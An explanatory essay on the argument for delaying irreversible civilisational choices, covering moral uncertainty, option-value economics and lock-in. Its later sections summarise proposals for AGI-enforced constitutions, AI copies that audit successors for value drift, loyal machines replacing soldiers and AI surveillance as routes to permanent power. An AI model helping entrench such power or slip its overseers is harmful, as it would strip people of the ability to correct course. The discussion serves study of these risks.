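# Keeping civilisation's options open: the value of deliberation, reversibility and unhurried change

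## The argument for keeping civilisation's options open

Some philosophers and economists argue that a civilisation unsure what it should aim for should postpone choices it cannot undo. They think humanity gains a great deal by staying able to deliberate for a long time and correct its course. The argument bears on how to govern new technologies, whether and when to settle space, and whether gradual development is better than rapid transformation.

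The argument starts from the moral mistakes of people who were confident they were right. The Romans kept slaves and crucified criminals, yet thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, grants that this was real progress, but the Romans could not see how much further they had to go. People who spent their lives on ethics did little better. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the examples of Aristotle, who defended slavery because it allowed some people to have good things in life, and Kant, who thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth.

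Williams argues by induction from the historical record that present society probably has grave moral blind spots. Nearly every society has had them, and the present one knows no more about its own than earlier ones knew about theirs. To reject this conclusion, one would have to suppose that the people now alive happen to be the first to get everything right. Williams finds that hard to believe of a generation whose parents grew up taking racial segregation for granted.

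One objection to this induction is that it judges the past by present values. If values merely drifted, every earlier society would still look wrong to us, and ours would look wrong to its successors, without anybody having learned anything. Williams is writing for moral realists, so he answers this objection by assuming that there are moral facts a society can be mistaken about. Readers who reject realism can still accept a weaker claim, that people often abandon values they were once sure of. That is enough to weaken confidence in present values, but not to show that later values will be better.

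His second argument does not rely on history. Suppose a society depends on fifteen moral judgements, for instance that its prisons, its treatment of animals and its neglect of distant poverty are not catastrophically wrong, and is 95 per cent sure of each. If the judgements are independent, the probability that all fifteen are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent, so at least one catastrophic error is more likely than not. But errors with a common source, such as a mistaken view about whose suffering counts, tend to occur together, and if the fifteen judgements were either all right or all wrong, the chance of any error would be just 5 per cent. Williams nevertheless thinks his calculation understates the risk, because the true list is much longer than fifteen, and because some of the possible errors exclude each other (punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them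 too leniently), which makes it more likely that a society commits one or the other. The 46 per cent should not be taken literally, but high confidence in each of many separate judgements does not justify high confidence that all of them are right.

Past societies could at least repair many of their mistakes, but in one case legislators tried to prevent the repair. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified it. Williams observes that even the defenders of slavery should have opposed it, because they should have recognised that they might be wrong. The case illustrates the larger argument because people could have objected to the amendment without knowing that slavery was wrong.

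Some future choices may be harder to undo than a clause in a constitution. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site about doing the most good, mentions decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) adds decisions people will make as artificial intelligence overtakes them, which he thinks could set the course of the future indefinitely.

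### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. We do not know which long-run future is best.
2. Deliberation would improve our knowledge.
3. Some of the choices ahead are irreversible: nobody could undo them at all, or only at a cost far greater than that of making them.
4. The people who inherit those choices would act on what deliberation had taught.
5. Waiting costs less than it gains.

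Therefore civilisation should delay its irreversible choices and protect its ability to change course.

The conclusion applies to irreversible choices, not to ordinary change. Williams rejects the policy of changing the world as little as possible, because a society that followed it would neglect any duties it has to make things better and would learn nothing, so that "our children would be as ignorant as we are". He wants faster intellectual progress and institutions flexible enough to act once people have recognised a mistake, and he would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war to get them. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore favour rapid research while seeing no urgency in settling the galaxy.

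Each premise is necessary. If the first were false and somebody did know which future was best, we would have nothing left to learn by deliberating, and waiting would only delay that future. Utopians with a finished plan believe they have this knowledge. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that from Plato's *Republic* onwards, one generation's perfect society has tended to look dystopian to later ones.

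Without the second premise, waiting would not reduce our ignorance. MacAskill compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but do know that they should climb to higher ground and look around. This helps only if they can see more from up there. If a civilisation debated for ten thousand years and was still as uncertain as when it began, it would have delayed its choice without making a good outcome more likely.

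If every choice were reversible, a civilisation could act on its best guess at once, watch what happened and correct any mistakes. People handle most questions this way, and they are usually right to, because trying something often teaches more than thinking about it. The method fails when a first mistake would leave no chance to try again. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes this point about threats to humanity's whole future: because there would be no second chance, humanity has to rely on foresight rather than trial and error.

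The fourth premise has no counterpart in the simplest economic cases. When the OECD explains why delay can have a value of its own, it lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more, which correspond to the first three premises. A firm that waits before building a factory will make the later decision itself, in its own interests. A civilisation that waits leaves the decision to other people, who may lack the power or the desire to use what has been learned. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* applies this objection to the worst possible futures. It argues that we can't count on the inhabitants of a terrible world to end it, because people able and willing to reflect and coordinate in that way would be unlikely to find themselves in such a world.

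All four premises could be true and delay could still be a mistake if it did too much harm, so the argument needs a fifth premise, that it would not. If Williams is right, present society is doing something terrible that it has not noticed, and its victims go on suffering while it deliberates. Delay also postpones benefits. Williams reports a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that finding a cure for old age one year later would mean more additional deaths than Canada has inhabitants. The first premise makes the fifth harder to defend, because the stronger the evidence that a society is gravely wrong about its values, the more it may be losing every year that it keeps them.

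The argument can have force even if its premises are uncertain. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each of the first four, and who treated them as independent, should be about 41 per cent sure that all four hold. When a choice is permanent, a 41 per cent chance of avoiding a very large mistake might well justify waiting, though it might not if waiting had serious drawbacks. To assess the fifth premise, one therefore has to judge how likely the benefit of waiting is, how large it is and how much would be lost by waiting, rather than only show that some benefit exists.

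### The vocabulary of the debate

Weighing chances in this way is reasoning by expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill illustrates it with a beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. Count the pleasure of the beer as 1 and the loss of one's life as *D*. The expected value of drinking is then

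0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × *D*,

which is negative as soon as *D* exceeds 99. Since death is worse than ninety-nine missed beers, one should leave the glass alone, even though drinking it would almost certainly turn out well. Advocates of delay see some permanent choices in the same light.

The drinker is uncertain about a fact, whereas moral uncertainty is about what is valuable or right. MacAskill thinks people should handle it in much the same way, by giving each moral view a probability and asking how good or bad an action would be if that view were true. He complains that moral philosophers tend to behave like football fans, who pick a side and stick with it. He also describes well-known problems with his proposal, starting with the lack of a common unit between moral theories. If killing one person to save five is gravely wrong on one theory, and not doing so is gravely wrong on another, it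 is unclear how to establish on which theory more is at stake. Worse, if lying is infinitely wrong on some theory, avoiding a lie would outweigh saving a hundred lives even if one gave that theory a probability of one in a million. The first premise does not require a solution to these problems, only that several views with a serious claim to be true disagree about which future is best.

Much of this literature comes from longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend a strong version of this view, on which the most important feature of what we do is, in many situations, its effect on the long-run future. They argue that an astronomical number of people could live in the future, and that the moral importance of a consequence does not depend on when it happens.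 One can accept the five premises without going so far, but longtermism makes the fifth much easier to believe. MacAskill calls ten thousand years of reflection "absolutely nothing" because he compares it with a future of billions of years. Someone who gives more weight to people living now will notice that ten thousand years is also some three or four hundred generations, each of which would bear part of the burden.

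An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery, and a world locked into some failed state. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops anything near the technology it could have had. This limits the argument for delay, because a civilisation that kept postponing its great choices for ever could bring about one of the catastrophes it hoped to avoid. Bostrom also sees a danger in committing to a future. Even if a perfectly reliable genie offered to grant humanity any future it wished for, and everyone agreed on the wish, humanity might still wish for the wrong thing.

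Three further terms come from discussion of artificial intelligence, which many recent authors regard as the most likely source of irreversible change. Artificial general intelligence is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence, as MacAskill uses the word, far exceeds the best humans in every domain. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI abilities that would occur if AI systems took over the research that improves them, with each advance bringing the next one sooner. The argument for keeping options open is older than these concerns and does not depend on them. But if an intelligence explosion is possible, civilisation could face several irreversible choices within a few years of each other, with little time to deliberate about any of them.

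### Where the argument comes from

In 1945 Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", correcting particular social evils one at a time, over pursuing an ideal society. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value delaying an irreversible decision. In a 2013 paper in *Global Policy*, Bostrom applied the idea of option value to humanity's uncertainty about its ultimate aims. Between 2018 and 2020 MacAskill and Ord proposed a long reflection, a period safe from catastrophe in which humanity would work out what is valuable before acting irreversibly. In 2026 MacAskill placed that proposal under the broader concept of viatopia, his word for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

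## What an option is worth when a choice cannot be undone

The economics of delay began with land, when Arrow and Fisher asked when a government should develop a wilderness it could never restore if it did not yet know what the wilderness was worth. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied a similar problem the same year. Analysts usually averaged the possible values and treated the result as the true one. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this biases the decision towards development, because it leaves out what the government might learn by waiting. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits that he and generations of other analysts made this mistake.

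### A choice between two blueprints

A small example brings out the bias. Suppose a civilisation must adopt one of two permanent plans, A or B. The right plan yields 100 and the wrong one 10, and on present evidence A is right with probability 0.6. Choosing A now is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64,

and choosing B is worth 46. If the civilisation could wait, at no cost, until it knew for certain which plan was right, it would get 100 either way. The option of waiting is therefore worth 100 − 64 = 36. An analyst who compared 64 with 46 and recommended A would have ranked the two plans correctly and still given bad advice.

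Evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose that waiting brings only the verdict of a long inquiry, which is right 80 per cent of the time whichever plan is the right one. Following the verdict yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, compared with 64 from adopting A straight away, so the option is worth 18. If the verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, following it also yields 64, and the option is worth nothing. A verdict for A would still raise the probability that A is right from 60 to 69 per cent, and a verdict for B would lower it to 50. But even at 50 per cent there is no reason to prefer B, so the civilisation may as well adopt A whatever the inquiry finds. Less accurate verdicts are worthless for the same reason, unless they are wrong so often that doing the opposite would be better. For a verdict that is right with probability *q*, where *q* is at least 0.6, the option is worth 90 ×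 (*q* − 0.6).

The value also depends on how confident the civilisation is to begin with. If it were 95 per cent sure of A, perfect knowledge would be worth only 4.5, and an inquiry with 80 per cent accuracy would be worth nothing, because the civilisation would still choose A whatever the inquiry found. Williams's argument about undetected moral errors is relevant because it suggests that people may be too confident in their plans. If they are 95 per cent sure but ought to be only 60 per cent sure, they are undervaluing the option by a factor of eight.

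The harder a choice is to reverse, the more value is lost in switching. Suppose the civilisation could adopt A now, learn the truth just as soon as if it had waited, and then change to B at a loss of *c*. It would switch only if A proved wrong, so choosing now would yield 100 − 0.4*c*, and waiting would yield 0.4*c* more. If the loss is 5, waiting gains only 2, which would hardly justify a long delay. Once the loss reaches 90, switching is no longer worthwhile, and waiting again gains the full 36.

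### The model in symbols

Fisher states the original argument with two periods. In the first, a planner either preserves a piece of land (*d* = 0) or develops it (*d* = 1). Developed land stays developed, but if she preserves it she can choose again in the second period. Let *B*₁(*d*) be the benefit in the first period, which she knows, and *B*₂(*d*, *θ*) the benefit in the second, which depends on something she does not know, *θ*, such as the medical usefulness of the plants that grow there. E stands for expected value. Developing now is worth

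*V*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)].

If the planner will learn *θ* before the second period, preserving the land is worth

*V*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}],

because she will then pick whichever use turns out better. An analyst who works with averages calculates instead

*V*\*(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)], E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]}.

The two formulas differ only in the order of E and max. *V*(0) is never smaller than *V*\*(0), because a planner who has learned *θ* can still do what she would have done in ignorance. It is larger if some possible value of *θ* would give her reason to choose differently. The value of developing now is the same in both, because development leaves her nothing to decide later. An analyst who uses *V*\*(0) in place of *V*(0) can therefore err only by understating the case for preservation.

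The result holds whether or not we expect good news. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, applies it to tropical rainforests, where research might well find that the standing forest is worth less than people now believe. The prospect of that research is still a reason to conserve more of the forest in the meantime, because people can act on either finding only if the forest is still there.

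Developing now can be the better choice even when it cannot be undone. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann corrected another economist, A. M. Freeman, who had confused two quantities. The first is the gain from taking learning into account, *V*(0) − *V*\*(0), which is never negative. The second is the advantage of preserving over developing, *V*(0) − *V*(1), which can be negative if development brings large enough immediate benefits. Arrow and Fisher had already warned in 1974 that irreversibility only lowers the benefits of an act, which one must still weigh against its costs.

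### Three quantities with one name

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the phrase "option value" in 1964 with a different meaning. Someone who is unsure whether she will ever visit a park might pay more to keep it open than her expected enjoyment of it is worth, and Weisbrod's option value is the difference. As Graham-Tomasi explains, it comes from people's aversion to risk, and it can exist even if nobody expects to learn anything. It can also be negative.

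Arrow and Fisher called their quantity, *V*(0) − *V*\*(0), quasi-option value, to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should take it into account. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related it to the value of information, and Fisher describes it as the value of information to a planner on condition that she preserves the land for now. That condition matters because quasi-option value may be positive even when development is so profitable that she should go ahead at once, in which case the information is of no use to her.

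In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck measured how much a firm gains from being able to postpone an investment instead of having to invest now or never. Their standard case is a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose the factory costs 1,100 and a widget sells for 110 this year, and from next year the price will be either 165 or 55, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income of 110 a year from next year is worth 1,100 today. Building now therefore brings an expected profit of 110 + 1,100 − 1,100 = 110, so an ordinary calculation would favour it. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up, for a profit of 165 + 1,650 − 1,100 = 715. Half of 715, discounted by one year, is 325. Being able to wait is therefore worth 325 − 110 = 215 to the firm.

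The quasi-option value of the same factory is 225. If the firm waited a year without learning anything, it would build for an expected profit of 110, worth 100 today. Learning raises that present value to 325. The two measures differ by 10, which is what the firm loses by putting off a profitable investment for a year. Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) extends a correction by the economists Mensink and Requate and works out exactly how the measures differ. Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is how much more someone gains by waiting and learning than by choosing at once.

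The difference can change the decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal chances, so starting today is worth 1. Somebody who waits learns the payoff and goes ahead only if it is 4, so waiting is worth 1.5 × *β*, where *β* is the value today of one unit received next period. If *β* is less than two-thirds, starting now is better and Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero, but the quasi-option value, *β*/2, is still positive.

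The argument for keeping civilisation's options open depends on Dixit and Pindyck's quantity, the gain from waiting compared with making the best choice now. In the two-blueprint example, this gain and the quasi-option value are both 36, but only because waiting loses nothing. If waiting lost 40, the quasi-option value would still be 36, yet the civilisation ought to choose at once. An advocate of delay must therefore show that the value of learning exceeds the loss from waiting.

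### When learning is a reason to act sooner

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the choice was all or nothing, or that benefits rose in proportion to the amount developed. Many choices are a matter of degree, with benefits that don't rise in proportion. The economist Larry Epstein gave a general test for these in 1980. Suppose someone chooses an amount *x* now and can expect better information before the next decision. Let *J* be the most they can then expect to gain, given *x* and their beliefs by that time. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) state that if the slope of *J* with respect to *x* is a concave function of those beliefs, the prospect of better information never raises the best *x*, and if the slope is convex, it never lowers the best *x*.

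The test works because better information spreads out later beliefs, so that they end up close to 0 or 100 per cent instead of staying near 60. If the amount that one more unit of *x* adds later is a concave function of those beliefs, spreading them out lowers its expected value, and one should choose less *x*. If the function is convex, the expected value rises, and one should choose more.

Investing more now can sometimes leave more options open later. Suppose a firm buys machines now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they can't, the firm should buy more, because with few machines it could not take advantage of a high price. Narain and colleagues therefore define the irreversibility effect as a move towards the most flexible choice, which is not always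 the smallest investment. A civilisation that wants to keep its options open might likewise have to build a lot, including the research capacity it would need to recognise a mistake.

The case for restraint is also less clear when harm accumulates. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a society that consumes something that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption over time. Their main example is carbon dioxide, for which "wait until we know more" could mean waiting before emitting or waiting before cutting emissions. They ask whether people should consume less now if scientists are going to learn more about the danger. Better-informed people can fit their sacrifices to the actual danger, which is a reason to leave some of the sacrifices until then. But later exposure will depend on what the scientists find,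 which makes the future riskier as seen from today, and people often save more when the future is riskier.

The balance depends on two properties of the utility function *v*, the value people get from consumption. Risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a riskier future leads them to save. In Gollier and colleagues' model, the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the common case where an extra unit of consumption is worth *c*^(−*γ*) at consumption *c*, risk aversion is *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so *γ* must be less than 1. Economists often assume a higher figure. If *γ* is 2, so that an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect substance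 now. Some prevention may still be right, but less than if no new knowledge were coming.

Narain and colleagues reply that Epstein's test gives a sufficient condition for caution, not a necessary one, so caution may still be right in a case that fails the test. They think real exceptions are unusual. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, confirms that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another, which is what a high *γ* means in the utility functions just described. So the exceptions may not be so unusual. They matter for changes that a civilisation makes by degrees, but not for the two-blueprint example, where the choice is all or nothing and the original result applies.

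Precaution can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that a society unsure about the climate can make two mistakes it cannot undo. It can emit too much and suffer permanent damage, or it can spend heavily on pollution-control equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. The possibility of learning more is a reason to hold back on both emissions and spending. In the two-blueprint example, the civilisation could stop waiting whenever it liked. But if waiting required a world authority strong enough to stop anyone from acting early, and nobody could later dismantle that authority, waiting would itself be a permanent choice.

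The argument so far assumes that knowledge arrives whether or not anybody acts. But sometimes people can learn only by doing the thing they are unsure about, as when a company has to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. How much it does so depends on how quickly the learning tails off. If a few exploratory wells reveal nearly everything, the need to learn doesn't justify exploiting the whole field. They also don't think such cases are typical. Finding out whether the plants in a forest have medical uses takes biologists, and clearing the forest would not help. Moral questions can be of either kind. People can study the arguments about a form of society without living in it, but they may not find out what such a life is like until somebody tries it.

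### From a firm to a civilisation

*Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the EA Forum, mentions that people have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk. This is a natural argument, since an extinct civilisation has no choices left. However, the models rest on several assumptions that are reasonable for a firm but doubtful for a civilisation.

In the models, one person learns the truth and acts on it, but in a civilisation the evidence may be scattered among millions of people who never put it together. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain how this can happen even if everyone is rational. People decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Each has private evidence that is right more than half the time, and can see what earlier people did but not their evidence. If the first two adopt,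 the third should adopt as well, even if her own evidence is against it, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than hers. Nobody can then infer her evidence from her choice, and everyone after her is in the same position, so learning stops.

If each person's evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, the crowd in the model settles on the wrong action about 37 per cent of the time. If people could see each other's evidence, a large enough crowd would almost certainly choose correctly. In the two-blueprint example, waiting would be worth about 3 if the crowd's verdict were right 63 per cent of the time, but nearly 36 if people pooled the same evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a little new information can turn such herds round. That can correct a fashion or a surgical fad, but it helps much less if the herd has already done something permanent.

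The models also have no need of the fourth premise, because the person who waits is the one who later chooses.

The payoffs are also harder to agree on than a firm's, which can be counted in money. People who disagree about which blueprint is right are likely to disagree about how bad the wrong one would be. If the wrong plan is worth −1,000 instead of 10, perfect knowledge is worth 440 instead of 36. The value of waiting to settle a moral question therefore depends partly on the answer to that question, and people who think the wrong plan merely disappointing will see far less reason to wait than those who think it monstrous. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) is closer to this situation than the simple models are, because it deals with uncertainty about future preferences. It argues that such uncertainty can be a powerful reason to conserve natural assets, equivalent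 under certain conditions to discounting future benefits at a lower rate. But this kind of calculation judges success by whatever people come to prefer, whereas someone with moral doubts wants to know whether the later preferences would be better.

Finally, a contract fixes how long an investor can use a share option, but nothing guarantees how long a civilisation's options will last. A catastrophe might destroy the choice during the wait, or one impatient government or company might commit everybody to a plan while the others were still deliberating. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that, even without such an event, delay often gradually reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. With payoffs of 100 and 10, the figure of 36 is therefore an upper limit, which the civilisation reaches only if both plans are still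 available and worth as much when the knowledge arrives.

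## Irreversibility, path dependence and lock-in

The two-blueprint example assumed that both plans were permanent. According to the third premise, some real choices are permanent too. Testing that premise requires knowing what makes a choice irreversible and what could stop its effects from fading.

### Costly to undo, or impossible to replace

In a trivial sense every act is irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have the afternoon back. A useful notion of irreversibility has to concern how difficult or expensive it is to restore something like the earlier situation, which is a matter of degree. With enough money people can often return a developed site to its original state, and even a lost forest can be restored,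 but nobody can bring back the dead. Likewise, in the two-blueprint example, the value of waiting rose with the loss from switching plans.

Sunstein concludes that a permanent change justifies caution only if it is also for the worse and large enough to matter. The loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, and the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife might be, but neither would justify a special policy.

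People who call a loss irreversible may mean that it would be very expensive to undo, which is the economist's conception used in the previous section. They may also mean that nothing could replace what was lost. Money cannot replace a species of tiger, and an artificial watercourse cannot replace a wild river that people value for its origins and history. Sunstein argues that compensation for such losses leaves something missing, though he does not claim that the things lost are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other goods all the time. He thinks the economic conception fits climate change best, and the idea of irreplaceable loss fits the extinction of species.

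The calculations in the previous section put every outcome on a single scale, so they can only represent the economic conception. A plan worth 100 might eliminate every language but one, and someone could accept that total and still mourn the lost languages. However, Sunstein admits that the idea of irreplaceable loss does not determine how much to spend on preventing it.

Some changes last even though people could undo them. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on government projects that begin before officials have properly studied their environmental effects. Breyer thought courts should often halt such projects because people are deeply reluctant to tear down what they have built, so a proper study may come too late to matter. Even if a half-built road is reversible, the decision to build it is not correctable if nobody would remove the road after learning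 that it was a mistake.

### What counts as lock-in

A similar problem arises for whole societies, and it has shaped how philosophers define lock-in. Ord's *The Precipice* defines it as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) because applying it requires first deciding whose ability to make changes counts. For example, a government might create citizens who have full legal power to change its laws but never use it because they do not want to.

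Finnveden and his co-authors instead define lock-in by probability. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still at all likely. If five forms of world government each had a 20 per cent chance of prevailing, and a treaty raised the chance of one to 96 per cent and cut each of the others to 1 per cent, the treaty would be a lock-in. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a feature can be locked in without anyone alive knowing it.

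Finnveden and colleagues are mainly concerned with global value lock-in. Powerful people or institutions might come to hold many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They also count cases that eventually end, as long as these last for millions of years and greatly affect how good the future is.

They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a society that hastily locks in its first guess from one that would still listen to a new argument but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Both have few likely futures left. Someone who wants to keep civilisation's options open therefore can't treat all lock-in as bad, because successful deliberation would also end in a kind of lock-in.

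MacAskill thinks this definition is the best available but dislikes the term "lock-in". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), he objects that it suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas in one of the central cases a group of rulers could change society at any time but never will. He also doesn't want to require that society stay the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might change dramatically over the centuries, but it could still matter a great deal which of them had won.

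He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the expected value of the future. On this view, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between it and smaller amounts.

### What has kept societies changing

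Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden and colleagues attribute states' instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Each of these causes could weaken or disappear. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Nearly all the mechanisms for lock-in that he and Finnveden's group describe depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

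The most detailed proposal is for AI systems that enforce a constitution. A dominant government, or an alliance, would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then give that system control of the army and police, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI when the text is unclear. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. Whenever later systems had learned so much that their goals might have shifted, it would start up the original AGI and ask it whether they were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to letting the Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's machines would do.

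Copying protects the stored system against accidental damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five is wrong about once in 100,000. These odds hold only if the errors are independent, which is why the copies have to be far apart.

Copying does not prevent an AI from changing its values as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else people know, and an AGI's might be too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could refer important decisions to freshly restarted copies, give several copies the same facts in a different order to see whether they agree, and have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. If some argument still changed the AIs' values, the institution could keep them away from it. The most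 extreme option, and the most worrying for the argument about deliberation, would be to halt philosophy altogether, so that even incoherent values would survive because nobody was allowed to examine them.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such an institution could last millions of years on Earth, which would be compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the case for giving this at least a 20 per cent chance is fairly robust. These estimates concern what people could build if they tried, and are weak evidence of whether anyone will.

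Rulers with indefinite lifespans would not face the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin making a digital copy of his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with further copies. For biological rulers, the effect might be small. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated, presumably because most lose power in other ways. However, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

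Even rulers who die might choose the values of whoever comes next. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose designers will decide what they want, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to love the regime. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, even in a democracy, a generation that designed its successors to share its morals would end that progress, perhaps without meaning to.

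People might also make their own values permanent. Someone able to edit their own mind could make their faith immune to evidence, or adopt a preference that protects itself, such as a desire both to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire. Social pressure might lead many people to do this, for instance to prove that they would never sympathise with views their community abhors. These choices would matter most if the same people then held power for a very long time.

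Other developments would make the world less disruptive. Once people have invented all the major technologies, a point called technological maturity, no new invention could upset the social order as agriculture and printing did. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid many mistakes and natural disasters. If power were concentrated in one country or person, no rival could force a change. Rebellion would also become harder, because loyal machines could replace the soldiers and officials that every past regime relied on. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that assigning one AI to watch each person would use only a small part of the economy, though they doubt that a dominant institution would need to do this.

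A world with many independent powers could be just as stable if defence were much easier than attack. In the past, defenders have never kept such an advantage, because attackers eventually found ways through castle walls and trenches. MacAskill thinks it could last in space, if whoever settled a star system could hold it against any attacker. Power over the whole future might then depend on how people first divided up the stars. Giving star systems to whoever arrived first would keep power with the groups that had the most at that moment, while auctioning them would keep it with the richest. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take at most a few hours of the Sun's energy output, so the division might come soon after an intelligence explosion.

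### How ten years could become permanent

Nobody would need all of this technology at the outset. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can count on staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. If each term is twice as long as the last, they will have ruled for 10,230 years by the end of the tenth. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

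Leaders who survive the first round may still fall later. If they had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten, and if the rounds went on for ever they would certainly fall. Their rule could last for ever only if the risk kept shrinking. If it were 10 per cent in the first round and halved each time, the chance that they never fell would be about 81 per cent. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on whether rulers can keep making themselves safer faster than new dangers appear.

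Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to think they might. Leaders could spread the cost over time, improve the technology gradually and put off deciding which values to preserve. They might also begin without meaning to hold power permanently. If AI packed centuries of invention and conflict into a few years, officials who wanted only to survive until retirement would have to make society much more stable, and making it more stable still might then take little extra effort. Others would act from conviction. MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. If permanent power can grow out of temporary power, the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever.

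MacAskill believes that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, removing a third of the variance would mean shifting those chances to about 79 and 21 per cent, in either direction, which is a large change but still leaves the outcome uncertain. He reached the figure by judgement rather than from a model. It rests partly on how soon he expects AGI, for which he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance by 2045.

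### Four test cases

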